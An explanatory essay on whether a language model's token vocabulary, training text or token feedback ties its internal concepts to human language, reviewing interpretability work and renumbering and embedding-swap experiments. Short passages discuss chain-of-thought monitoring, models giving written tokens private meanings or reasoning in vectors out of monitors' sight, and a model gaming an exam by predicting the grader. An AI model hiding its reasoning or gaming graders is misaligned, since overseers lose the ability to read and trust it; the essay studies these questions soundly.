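# Does the token vocabulary anchor a language model's internal concepts to human language?

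## How human-language tokens enter a model's computation

A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. It reads and writes text in units called tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, characters or bytes. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can use. Between reading one token and writing the next, the model works only on long lists of numbers. People disagree about how closely those numbers follow human concepts. One view is that constantly returning to words keeps a model's internal representations close to ours, and that a system that reasoned without words would drift towards alien abstractions, meaning useful representations that people cannot state in their own concepts, or can state only at impractical length. Another view is that words are just the form of the model's input and output, and that its internal representations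 were never tied to them. Judging between these views requires knowing where words enter the model's computation.

### From words to vectors and back

A program called a tokenizer splits text into pieces called tokens. It would probably split the unfinished sentence "The river bank was" into four tokens, one per word, and a rarer word such as "mudlarking" into several. Developers fix the list of possible tokens before the model starts training. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues, 2024) describes the choice of list as a compromise, because short tokens can combine to spell anything, while long ones make a text quicker to process. The most common method chooses tokens that spell text compactly, so they often don't match units of meaning.

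Each token has a number, and an embedding table holds one vector, a list of perhaps 4,096 values, for each token number. The model looks up the vector for each of the four tokens. At this stage "bank" has the same vector it would have in a sentence about mortgages.

The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Nearly all large language models use a design called the transformer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes its core as a communication channel, the residual stream. Each token position has a running vector, and every layer reads from that vector and adds its result to it. Within each layer, attention first moves information between positions, for instance from "river" to "bank", so that the vector at "bank" can come to represent the edge of a river. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. The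 original embedding stays in the running sum unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative.

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector at "was" into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities, and the program picks a token, say "muddy". In the next step, token feedback, the program adds "muddy" to the end of the input, looks up its vector in the embedding table, and runs the layers again at the new position. A reasoning model may repeat this loop thousands of times before it answers, and the intermediate text it writes is its chain of thought.

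The model uses tokens only at the input, at the output, and in the feedback step that joins the two. The rest of the computation uses vectors, which are only loosely tied to words. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. The seventeenth number in a vector therefore has no fixed meaning. They also found that in large models the embeddings and unembeddings occupy a fairly small share of the available dimensions, which leaves most of the stream free to carry information between layers. Without its layers, the model would be a table of which token tends to follow which ("Barack", then "Obama"), so any more sophisticated prediction depends on the layers, which operate on vectors.

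Words still influence a model's middle layers, because ordinary pretraining adjusts every weight according to how well the final scores predicted the next token of some text. A vector in a middle layer must therefore eventually help predict some token. This is a weak constraint, because the vector doesn't have to resemble any word as long as later layers can turn it into good scores.

### What passes from one step to the next

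The model carries more from one step to the next than the token it has just written. When the layers run at "muddy", attention can read the vectors at all earlier positions, which the program stores in the key–value cache. If the vectors computed at "was" already encode that the story is heading for a flood, the layers at "muddy" can use that information even though the word "flood" has not appeared.

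However, attention cannot carry information from a later layer back to an earlier one. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) explains that, within one pass, a position reads earlier positions only from the layer below, so information travels at most as many steps as there are layers. Something that layer 30 computes at "was" can reach layer 31 at "muddy", but it cannot reach layer 2 there unless the model writes it as a token and reads that token back in. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long chain of serial reasoning in a transformer must pass through the written chain of thought at some point.

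This holds for the standard design. Some newer models have recurrent depth: they run the same layers several times before writing a token. This gives the output of later layers a second route back to earlier ones, without passing through a token. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…*, relays a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does this with part of its network. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning author, thinks the report is probably true but found no official confirmation. He quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Latent reasoning, informally called neuralese, goes further and carries out whole reasoning steps in vectors without writing a token between them.

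### How much a token holds, and how much a vector holds

Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, and only if all the tokens were equally likely beforehand, which they never are in real prose. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, almost 4,000 times as much. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) does the same calculation for a narrower vector and reports a ratio of about 2,700.

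Comparisons like this are a common argument for expecting models to stop reasoning in writing. The essay *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* adds that information is lost twice, first when the final vector becomes a distribution over tokens and again when the program samples a single token from it. Most of the loss probably happens during sampling. The unembedding turns 4,096 numbers into 100,000 scores, and one could in principle recover nearly the whole vector from those scores, but not from the one sampled token.

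Still, the raw figure is a poor guide to how much capacity a model uses, because two vectors that differ only in the last decimal place usually lead to the same output. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) counts only a vector's effective coordinates, d, and the number of distinguishable values along each, B, which gives a capacity of d × log₂B bits. As a hypothetical example, 30 effective coordinates with 16 distinguishable values each would hold 120 bits, or about as much as seven tokens. Even this formula assumes that every combination of values can occur.

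In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested how much text a single input vector can hold in practice. They froze a model, placed one adjustable vector in front of its input, and tuned that vector until the model could reproduce a given passage from it. With Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, the model reproduced passages of up to 1,568 tokens with at least 99% of the tokens correct. The vector's 65,536 bits could in theory encode about 3,860 tokens. The gap is much larger when measured in bits, because the model can predict much of ordinary prose without the vector. The vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text by roughly 4,900 bits, about 7% of the theoretical capacity. The figure for strings of random words was similar, about 4,500 bits, so the limit seems to depend more on the model and the vector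 than on the kind of text.

A vector can hold that much when someone tailors it to one passage, but the numbers look smaller when a model runs normally. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) estimated how many independent ways the activations vary, and got between 5 and 38 in models whose vectors have 768 to 4,096 numbers. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) measured how many directions of the vector a prediction needs. For 34% of tokens, 8 were enough, but 39% needed more than 128, and these were mostly rare tokens. The two results don't fully agree, perhaps partly because a surface with few dimensions can curve through many directions. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2025) estimated the information in the hidden vectors of Llama 3.2-1B. At each layer, it grew with the length of the preceding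 text and then levelled off, as if the layer had a fixed bandwidth.

Even after all these corrections, a vector can carry nearly 300 times as much information as one token, by Kuratov and colleagues' figure. That capacity doesn't show whether the information is foreign to human language, and the vectors in that experiment held several pages of plain English. The spare capacity gives a model room for ideas that have no wording, but whether training puts any there is a separate question.

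### Features, superposition and dictionary learning

To find out whether a vector contains human concepts, researchers usually break it down into features. A feature is a direction or other simple structure in a model's activations that represents one property of the input or of the computation. The classic examples are the directions for gender and royalty in word embeddings. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Toy Models of Superposition* and admit that a satisfactory general definition of a feature is hard to find.

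A vector of two numbers can hold more than two features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each was rarely active, the network packed in extra features at angles to one another, which researchers call superposition.

Five arrows of length one, spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle, can represent French, law, sport, cookery and irony, in that order. We store "French" as the French arrow. To read a stored vector, we measure how far it points along each of the five arrows. For the French arrow, French scores 1, its two neighbours score 0.31, and the two far arrows score −0.81. If we then subtract 0.31 from every score and set anything negative to zero, only French is left. When French and sport occur together,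 their arrows are added and partly cancel. Each scores 0.19, while law, which lies between them, scores 0.62. After the subtraction only law is left, so a French match report is read as a legal text. This is called interference, and packing five concepts into two dimensions is useful only if such combinations are rare.

Dictionary learning works backwards from a large collection of activation vectors. It looks for a list of directions, usually more than the vectors have dimensions, such that each vector is the sum of just a few of them. The common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small two-layer network. The first layer turns a vector into a long list of feature strengths, and the second rebuilds the vector from that list. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. It also penalises the total strength used, which pushes most strengths to zero. The directions in the second layer are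 the dictionary. Given enough vectors from the toy example, the method should recover something close to the five arrows.

It would not recover their names, which someone has to supply afterwards. Cho and colleagues describe the usual procedure, which is to show a language model the texts along with how strongly the feature responds to each token, and ask for a short phrase such as "freedom-related terms". A direction doesn't mathematically need to have such a phrase, so a feature can be real and useful without a name. Some directions respond to many kinds of unrelated text.

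### Three things that could tie a model to human concepts

The claim that language keeps a model's thinking close to ours can mean that this happens because of the symbols in its vocabulary, because it is trained on human text, or because its output tokens are fed back as input. These three versions predict different things.

Most vocabularies consist largely of human words and fragments of words, and Zimmerman and colleagues treat tokens partly as semantic primitives, the smallest blocks from which a model builds meaning. However, the model receives only a token's number, not its spelling. Shuffling the numbers before training produces an equivalent model, so a token's resemblance to the English word "bank" cannot affect what the model learns. This is a good reason to doubt a strong version of the claim that tokens anchor a model's concepts to human language, though where the tokenizer splits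 text might still matter. If tokens are the anchor, a model that learns from the same texts in another coding, such as bytes, should end up with noticeably different and less human concepts.

In Zimmerman and colleagues' account, tokens also carry the patterns in human language, so the text itself would be the anchor. People wrote it about things that people notice, and much of it follows the steps by which people reason. The computer scientist Luke Zettlemoyer similarly says in Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* that models can learn whatever reasoning patterns exist in text, and that this keeps their reasoning similar to humans'. If he is right, switching to new symbols should weaken the tie to human language only a little as long as the patterns survive, while removing the text should weaken it a lot. A model that learns from protein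 sequences, for example, should form features that track proteins, even though it has a vocabulary and may write its tokens one at a time as a chatbot does. Long training on rewards for correct answers, with no human text to imitate, might also gradually loosen the tie.

Token feedback is the anchor that matters most to people who want to monitor models by reading their chains of thought. Korbak and colleagues argue that hard tasks force a model to reason through written tokens, but that this does not make the tokens readable, because the model could in principle give them private meanings. In their account, the "natural language prior" that the model acquires from human text in pretraining prevents this. *Ceiling of a Task* likewise notes that a chain of thought does not have to be human-readable to give a model extra power.

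If token feedback is nevertheless an anchor in its own right, replacing the written token with a vector should let the intermediate steps drift into states that can't be put into a few words. The essay *Reflections on Neuralese* predicts this drift, arguing that token embeddings are very sparse in the space of possible vectors, so much of that space is far from any token. The prediction applies to what passes from one step to the next. Features within a single pass never had to go through a token, so removing token feedback should not directly change them, although further training without it might.

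Real systems seldom separate the effect of the token vocabulary from the effect of training on human text. Coconut, an early latent reasoning system, was built from GPT-2, which had already learned from human text. If Coconut's vectors turn out to be readable, that earlier training may be the reason. A protein model differs from a chatbot in both its symbols and its data, so strange features in the protein model could come from either difference.

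## Why training on human text might, or might not, produce human concepts

People who argue about whether a model's concepts are human often mean different things by "alien". Some mean an idea that happens to have no word, while others mean a mind whose workings nobody could ever understand. Evidence for one is often not evidence for the other.

### Three grades of alien

An unnamed concept has no word, but a sentence can explain it, as with "the last evening before a deadline". People can capture an unwieldy concept only with a very long description, perhaps hundreds of pages of conditions and exceptions. A tangled representation is useful to the model but doesn't separate into features, so a description of it could only list the raw numbers. Unwieldy concepts and tangled representations count as alien abstractions, but unnamed concepts don't, because people can state them easily.

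The grade depends on who is listening. A layman may have no word for entropy, but a physicist can give him the gist by saying that it measures how many arrangements of a thing's atoms would look the same from outside. The physicist could define gauge symmetry, a principle behind modern theories of the fundamental forces, for another physicist in one line, but the layman would need years of mathematics to understand the definition. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on a University of Chicago site about existential risk, describes an imaginary physicist who arrives in the year 500 with a collection of electronics and struggles to explain how they work. Some long descriptions therefore become shorter once the listener has learned the concepts in between, though perhaps not all do.

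In the discussion under Wentworth (2024), *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth describes an AI that models the whole world directly in quantum fields. Its model contains people only as simulations of the fields that make them up, and the AI doesn't use concepts like "person" or "promise" in its reasoning. To give it an instruction in its own terms, someone would have to specify the instruction down to the quantum level. Wentworth doesn't expect a strong AI to work this way. He uses the example to show that a system could be very capable, and could deal with people successfully, without using human concepts.

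Every basic term in that AI's model is a human concept, since physicists came up with the idea of quantum fields. The model is alien only because its translation is so long, which makes it an extreme case of an unwieldy concept rather than a tangled one. Translation can also be easy in one direction and hard in the other. One commenter points out that an adult can follow a four-year-old's theory that the government does bad things because it has bad people in it, but the four-year-old could not follow the adult's theory. Wentworth mainly worries about translating human concepts into an AI's terms, but interpreting a model's activations requires translating the other way.

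A tangled representation is more like an encrypted file, in which every bit matters to the content but no small group of bits stands for anything by itself. It is hard to show that a model contains such a representation, because a failed decomposition may only mean that the tool was poor. A researcher who was first author on a paper about GPT-4 autoencoders, commenting on the same post, warns that features often look easier to explain than they are. The researcher's team found a neuron in GPT-2 that seemed to respond to the word "stop" but ignored most instances of it. It was actually responding to "don't stop" and "won't stop", which is a short explanation. But other features responded to some words in, say, financial news and not to others, for no reason the team could find. Those features could be tangled, or unwieldy, or ordinary features that the autoencoder had divided badly.

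### The argument for an anchor

Another commenter on Wentworth's post argues that training on lots of English strongly favors a model that develops a solid translation layer from its internal concepts to English. By Occam's razor, the commenter concludes, those concepts should lean towards an English speaker's.

The argument that training on human text produces human concepts has four premises: the model must output human words at each step; predicting those words requires the distinctions that people make; using those distinctions internally takes less computation than using others and translating; and training finds the solution that takes less computation.

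A standard model scores human tokens at every position, but not everything it computes there helps predict the next one. During training, the correction for a badly predicted token also changes the computation at earlier positions, because attention connects them. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* concludes that training therefore directly optimises earlier computation to be useful later, which improves prediction over the whole sequence. A vector in the middle of one paragraph may carry information that only becomes useful in the next. The requirement to produce words constrains the last layer most, and earlier layers progressively less.

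The claim about distinctions seems the safest of the four. A model that couldn't tell a river bank from a lending bank would be bad at predicting the words that follow, as would one that couldn't recognise sarcasm or tell a debt from a favour. If people's choice of words depends on something, a good predictor must be able to recover it, but the predictor need not store it in human form. The quantum-field AI could recover all of it by simulating the writer and reading off what she types. Wentworth, who says he is playing devil's advocate, adds that such a system might do better in an exam by predicting what the grader will mark as correct than by thinking about what the questions mean.

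So the argument depends mostly on cost. Suppose that modelling some part of the world in human concepts costs C_H, and that modelling it equally well in other concepts costs C_A, plus T for the translation into words. Human concepts are then the cheaper choice whenever

C_H < C_A + T.

This holds easily for quantum fields, because C_A is astronomically large. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* makes the same point with a cannonball, whose flight takes far less computation to predict with classical mechanics than with quantum mechanics. But the essay also gives a reason to expect the opposite in some cases, which is that a more advanced mathematical concept can make many problems easy at once by showing that each is an instance of a structure with a known solution. C_A is then well below C_H. If the model can learn the translation once and reuse it, T also matters less as the number of problems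 grows. A larger model trained on more varied text would have more opportunities to benefit from such concepts, so the anchor could weaken as models grow even if nobody removed any tokens.

Human concepts may also be efficient only for humans. People can hold about seven items in mind at once, and many of our concepts are presumably a way of coping with that limit, whereas a language model can attend to a small book. One commenter who makes this comparison thinks that models could in principle form far more complex thoughts than people do, but don't because their training text contains nothing like them. The commenter thinks this might change if developers trained models on the output of other models in a closed loop. On this account, training on human text keeps a model's concepts human, partly because it never rewards better ones.

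As for the last premise, training adjusts the weights a little at a time, with later learning building on whatever helped early, rather than searching all possible solutions for the most efficient one. This probably favours rough human summaries at first, since they improve predictions quickly, but they may not survive in a much larger model.

A model's concepts may also differ from human ones in situations that the training text doesn't cover. One participant in the discussion imagines a system that learned to predict a philosopher's remarks. It might have modelled her beliefs, or it might have tracked the sound waves in her room or the memory of a computer that stored her works. These methods give the same predictions while she is there but different ones after she leaves, when the system's version of "what the philosopher would say" may no longer have anything to do with philosophy. Another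 participant replies that developers test models on data held back from training and would soon notice the failure. That is a fair answer for ordinary products, but it helps less where no human judgement exists to compare with, which was the situation the first participant had in mind.

The argument moderately supports the idea that human text anchors a model's concepts, mainly for models with limited capacity and for subjects that people write about a lot. It doesn't support the idea that the symbols in the vocabulary are themselves an anchor. It also doesn't depend on token feedback, because its premise about output concerns what a model must predict in training, which is human words whether or not the model later reads its own words back in.

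### Predicting a text takes more than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky also disputes the premise about distinctions. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he argues that predicting a text can require more than its author knew. Suppose the internet contains a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, then the primes. Someone writes the line "8633, 89, 97" by multiplying 89 by 97. A predictor is given 8633 first and has to find its factors, a task no one can do when the primes are large.

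Yudkowsky also gives less artificial examples of text that is harder to predict than to write. The numbers in the results section of a scientific paper come from an experiment, so predicting them well means predicting the experiment. News reports describe events that perhaps no human could have foreseen. A predictor has to work out which mistake a particular person will make, though the person makes it without any such effort. A writer may spend hours on a passage that the model has to predict with one pass through its layers for each token. Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is different from being human and harder, so it would be surprising if models ended up thinking the way people do.

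Yudkowsky's examples show that the prediction task keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability. They are weaker evidence about how models think. One critic in the comments objects that the essay shows only that the training task is a prediction task, while its title and last line are about what the trained models are. Predicting the text in the factoring example takes more arithmetic than writing it did, but "factor" is a human concept. For training to produce alien concepts, there must be some regularity that helps to predict text and that nobody has noticed. Scientific results are one plausible source. Authorship is another, because, as Yudkowsky stresses, it is hard to work out exactly who is talking. A model could probably do this partly from tiny habits of phrasing that the writer never thought about, and a feature that tracked many such habits together might well be unwieldy.

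*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a reason for caution about all such inferences. At the level of description where an AI predicts the next token, a person predicts the next piece of sensory data, and few people would try to deduce the concept of marriage from that. We can't tell from the objective alone whether the concepts that serve it are human, which is as much a problem for the anchor argument as for Yudkowsky's conclusion.

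### Whether the world fixes the concepts

Human concepts may be common to people and models for a reason that has little to do with language. Wentworth, in slides on the subject, describes abstraction as summarising the information in one chunk of the world that is relevant far away. In symbols, f(X) is a good summary of a chunk X for distant things Y if

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)),

that is, if someone who knows the summary can predict Y as well as someone who knows every detail.

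A litre of air in a bottle contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, each with its own position and velocity. These details average out, so roughly only the temperature, pressure and amount of gas affect anything on the other side of the room. Wentworth says that, empirically, one can pick chunks of the world whose effects far away can be summarized this briefly, and that science couldn't work as it does if this weren't true fairly often. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that most human concepts are summaries of this kind and that a wide range of minds converge on approximately the same ones. "Tree" and "apple" would then be useful concepts for almost anything that has to predict our world, even without training on text.

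If Wentworth is right, text is only one source of evidence about the world, and a model trained on video should learn many of the same concepts. Finding human concepts in a language model doesn't favor his view over the view that text is the anchor, because we would expect them under either. Models trained on something other than text are a better test, and researchers have measured some convergence between vision and language models. A commenter under his post, apparently Wentworth, guesses that convergence happens mainly because physical influence travels locally through space and time. Someone then suggests testing this by training models only in simulated worlds with many more dimensions, where they should learn unfamiliar concepts if the guess is right.

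In a comment on *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth seems to think there is at least an 85% chance that the things people care about are natural abstractions, up from about 70% for a slightly stronger claim. He is less sure about human values themselves.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues against the hypothesis on the grounds that reality may allow many ways of dividing it up, and that which ones we use depends partly on our needs and our brains. For example, nobody would invent the concept "pawn" by studying pieces of wood, because it is useful only once someone has decided to play chess. The essay predicts that an advanced AI will produce many special-purpose concepts like this for activities that people have never thought about.

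Another critic agrees that very powerful systems will come to model the world in similar ways, but argues that their models will all differ from ours because ours makes too many errors. This seems to me the most serious objection, since a good summary of the world need not be one that humans have found.

In a 2024 post on why he is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, Wentworth's best guess is that Yudkowsky basically rejects natural abstraction. He quotes Yudkowsky's earlier claim that an AI's thoughts are "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth gives this view about a 10–20% chance of being right. If it were right, he would find a 99% probability of doom reasonable, because nobody could reliably express a human goal in the AI's terms.

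Yudkowsky's reply is milder than the passage Wentworth quotes. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects larger differences in concepts about possible actions, and the largest in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His example is the concept "easy to understand", since an AI might have nothing like human effort and might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them. The two men's disagreement about concepts is therefore mainly about which ones are shared, and Yudkowsky guesses that they disagree more about whether developers can make an AI pursue a chosen goal at all.

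Human text complicates Yudkowsky's example, because people constantly write about what they find easy or hard. A model that predicts this text well needs some version of the human concept of difficulty, if only to describe humans. It might still not use that concept to solve problems itself, just as an adult can understand a four-year-old's theory of government without relying on it. A commenter gives the example of a time traveller who tells the pharaoh Khufu that the sun god Ra will send a good harvest. If Khufu could read the visitor's brain, he would find the neurons for "Ra" active and wrongly conclude that the visitor saw the world as he did. Finding a feature for a human concept inside a model is similarly weak evidence about how the model reaches its answers, unless researchers also show that those answers depend on the feature.

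### Olah's conjecture about stronger models

Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019, thought that whether a model uses human concepts depends on how capable it is. Hubinger (2019), *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, describes this view after much discussion with Olah, but presents the account as Hubinger's own interpretation. In this account, simple models such as linear regression are easy to interpret because people can read their coefficients. Somewhat larger models are harder to interpret because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused versions. Models become easier to interpret again as they acquire the full concepts. Olah conjectured that at around human level they become harder to interpret a second time, as they move on to concepts that are still crisp but quite alien.

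The two low points involve different grades of alienness. A weak model's confused concepts are close to tangled, while a crisp alien concept separates cleanly from the others but is hard to understand because people lack the ideas to describe it. Hubinger suspects that the second low point would largely disappear if people had AI help interpreting the model, which fits the earlier point that the length of a description depends on the listener.

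Olah had some evidence for the rise, because he had found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. But both networks learned to sort photographs into categories that people had chosen, so the labels may have helped make their concepts human. The second fall was a guess about models that didn't yet exist. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* accepts the curve for theoretical concepts but doubts it for perceptual ones. Physicists have replaced their basic concepts since the ancient Greeks, but people still recognise dogs in much the same way, and there may be no better way to do it. If so, the two kinds of concept don't share a single peak, and a model could have alien concepts in mathematics but an ordinary concept of a dog.

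### What each view predicts without tokens

"Removing tokens" can mean letting a text-trained model reason in vectors, or training a model on something other than human text. *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) treats language models as a degenerate special case of world models, which simulate an environment, and rejects a sharp division between the two. That would make the loss of tokens a matter of degree. The predictions below are inferences from each position, since most of these writers were discussing other questions. None of these predictions implies that reasoning in vectors would by itself quickly make a model's concepts alien.

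| View | A text-trained model reasons in vectors | A model learns without human text |
|---|---|---|
| Human text is the anchor | Its concepts stay mostly human at first, but may drift if further training rewards only correct answers. | Its concepts lose their particular pull towards human ones. |
| Yudkowsky on prediction | Little changes, because predicting text never required the model to think like its authors. | Its concepts suit whatever process produced the new data. |
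| Wentworth on natural abstraction | Little changes, because the world still favours the same summaries. | It still learns concepts such as "tree", provided the data come from a world like ours. |
| Yudkowsky's reply to Wentworth | Concepts about the model's own thinking differ most from ours, with or without written tokens. | It may have a concept of electrons but none of "easy to understand". |
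| Olah's conjecture, in Hubinger's account | The model's ability matters more than the missing tokens. | Its concepts become clearer up to about human level and stranger beyond it. |

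## Experiments that change or replace the vocabulary

The least drastic way to remove human tokens from a model is to keep the text but change the symbols that encode it. Shuffling the token numbers before training produces an equivalent model. An example with a four-word vocabulary can show why.

### Renumbering four words

Suppose a vocabulary contains only "river", "bank", "was" and "muddy", numbered 1 to 4. The sentence "river bank was muddy" reaches the model as 1, 2, 3, 4. Before training, the program fills the four rows of the embedding table with random vectors, e₁ to e₄, so the layers receive e₁, e₂, e₃, e₄.

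If we now renumber the words so that "river" is 3, "bank" is 1, "was" is 4 and "muddy" is 2, the sentence becomes 3, 1, 4, 2. We then give a second model the same random vectors, but with e₁ in row 3, e₂ in row 1, e₃ in row 4 and e₄ in row 2, so its layers again receive e₁, e₂, e₃, e₄. If we reorder the unembedding in the same way, the second model gives number 2 the same score that the first gives number 4, and both numbers stand for "muddy". The two models make the same errors, so training makes the same corrections to their weights, and they remain equivalent at every later step.

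It may look like cheating to choose the second model's starting table by hand. But the program draws each row independently from the same distribution, so the probability of a table is

p(E) = p(e₁) × p(e₂) × p(e₃) × p(e₄),

and reordering the rows doesn't change the product. The convenient starting table is exactly as likely as the original. Renumbering therefore has no effect on which models training tends to produce, and the same is true of a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

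The argument holds only if the embeddings start out random, because a table that encoded each word's spelling would give the symbols some content. The tokenizer must also cut the text in the same places. If "river bank" becomes a single token, the sentence has three tokens instead of four, and reordering the embedding table's rows cannot undo that. Human concepts can therefore enter a model through the patterns in the text, and perhaps through the way the tokenizer cuts it, but not through the symbols themselves.

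### English in a made-up script

BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, learns by guessing words blanked out of a text. A multilingual version learned from Wikipedia in 104 languages, without translations to link them. Yet it could learn a task from English examples and then do it in another language. One explanation was that the languages share some tokens, such as numbers and web addresses, and that these lead the model to represent the other tokens similarly across languages.

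In *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, K, Wang and colleagues (2019) created a language they called Fake-English by shifting the Unicode number of every character in English Wikipedia by a large constant, so that the text shared no characters with any other language. They then trained BERT models on pairs of languages, taught each model a task in English or Fake-English, and tested it in the other language of the pair. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, so guessing would score about 33%.

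The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the second language. For the last two columns, the researchers also damaged the training text, either by swapping words around in both languages or by replacing the second-language text with random words drawn at their usual frequencies.

| Second language | Real English | Fake-English | Fake-English, words heavily shuffled | Fake-English, only word frequencies kept |
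|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 72.3 | 70.9 | 62.5 | 35.4 |
| Hindi | 60.1 | 59.6 | 43.1 | 36.3 |
| Russian | 66.4 | 65.7 | 53.6 | 34.4 |

Removing every shared symbol lowered scores by at most 1.4 points, while removing the patterns lowered them far more. With only word frequencies left, the models did little better than guessing. On a second task, finding the names of people and places, the made-up script had a statistically significant effect only for Russian, where the score fell from 57.1 to 54.2.

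K and colleagues also trained a model on real English and Fake-English together. After learning the sentence task in Fake-English alone, it scored 78.0% in Fake-English and 77.5% in real English. The model could not have exploited the constant shift between the two scripts, because BERT replaces each word piece with an arbitrary number before it reaches the layers, so it must have matched the two languages by how their words are used. Deeper models did this better. Among models with about the same number of parameters, the gap between Fake-English and Russian was 21.6 points with one layer and 11.3 points with 24.

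This is good but indirect evidence that the symbols are not the anchor. A classifier trained on one script works on the other only if the model represents both in similar ways, but those representations could be similar without resembling human concepts.

### New embeddings for an old model

Fake-English has the grammar of English. In *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019) tried the harder task of giving a model trained only on English the vocabulary of a different language. They trained a BERT model on English, then froze all its layers and trained a new embedding table on text in another language, such as Hindi, so that only the vectors for Hindi tokens could change. Next they put the English embeddings back and trained the model on a task in English. Finally, they swapped in the Hindi embeddings and tested the model on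 the same task in Hindi.

On the same sentence task, the basic method averaged 67.8% across 15 languages, including English. Giving each language its own vectors for word positions and adding noise while the model learned the task raised this to 70.0%. Models that had learned English and the other language together averaged 71.1% when the two had separate vocabularies and 70.4% when they shared one. Sharing a vocabulary seems to have lowered the scores slightly, probably because it left fewer entries for each language.

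Answering questions about a paragraph was harder. The basic method scored 61.1, against 67.0 for models trained on both languages. The score rose to 66.8 when the researchers inserted small trainable modules between the frozen layers, which suggests that the English layers lacked something the other languages needed. Another test suggests that the missing element was grammar. When Artetxe and colleagues gave English embeddings to models trained on other languages, these models did about as well as an English model at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. They were much worse at matching verbs to their subjects, where the English model scored 86.5% and one of the transferred models scored 58.4%.

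*Cross-Lingual Language Model Meta-Pretraining* (2021) reports a similar result. A model with frozen layers beat a standard multilingual model on three of five tasks, though it did even better when all its weights could change.

So the layers can use meanings learned in one language when the tokens come from another. This fits both the view that human text anchors the model's concepts and Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis.

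### Pictures, noise and binary codes

In an ordinary model, the vectors for "dog" and "cat" start out random, but training can move them close together, so the model might keep its human concepts in its table of token vectors. Bochkov (2025), in *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, prevented this by replacing the table with vectors that were made from pictures of the tokens and that training could not change. A program drew each token in a standard font, shrank the drawing to a small square and compressed the pixels into a vector. These vectors cluster by the length of the token rather than its meaning.

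Models with up to 0.5 billion parameters had almost exactly the same error during training with the frozen pictures as with trainable embeddings. When Bochkov replaced the pictures with random black-and-white noise, a model still learned, but 5 to 10 times more slowly. The pictures may have helped by showing which tokens share letters.

Bochkov also claims that frozen picture-based embeddings improve reasoning, because a model with them scored 22.29% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, while an otherwise identical model with trainable embeddings scored 11.37%. This is weak evidence because both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU's four-option questions.

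Meaningless inputs do not seem to slow learning in general, although noise did. *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (2026) describes models in which each of 65,536 tokens has a fixed 16-bit binary code, repeated to fill a vector of 1,024 numbers. Replacing the learned table with these codes removes 67.1 million trainable parameters. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Averaged over three training runs, it was 2.44 with a learned table and 2.36 with binary codes.

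The renumbering argument doesn't settle whether it matters which token gets which fixed code. Two tokens whose codes differ in one bit give the first layer almost the same input, so the choice of which tokens get similar codes could affect the model. To test this, the researchers scrambled the codes with a fixed, reversible rule and trained the models again. Perplexity was 2.39, so the assignment made little difference, at least for that one scrambling.

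These models still had a trainable output matrix with a vector for every token, so training could store information about word meanings there. *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (2026), which studies the same question in models of about 1.7 billion parameters, points out that distinct codes guarantee that a network can tell tokens apart, but how well it learns to use the differences has to be tested. Good predictions show that a model has learned to use them, but not that its internal features match those of an ordinary model, since two models can predict equally well in different ways.

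### Where the tokenizer cuts

The renumbering argument doesn't cover how text is cut into tokens, and the evidence on that is less reassuring. K and colleagues compared BERT models that read text as single characters, word pieces or whole words. For the Fake-English and Spanish pair, the character model scored 66.6% in Spanish, against 74.9% for word pieces and 74.4% for whole words. The character model also scored lower in Fake-English, so it may have been a weaker model overall rather than one with different concepts.

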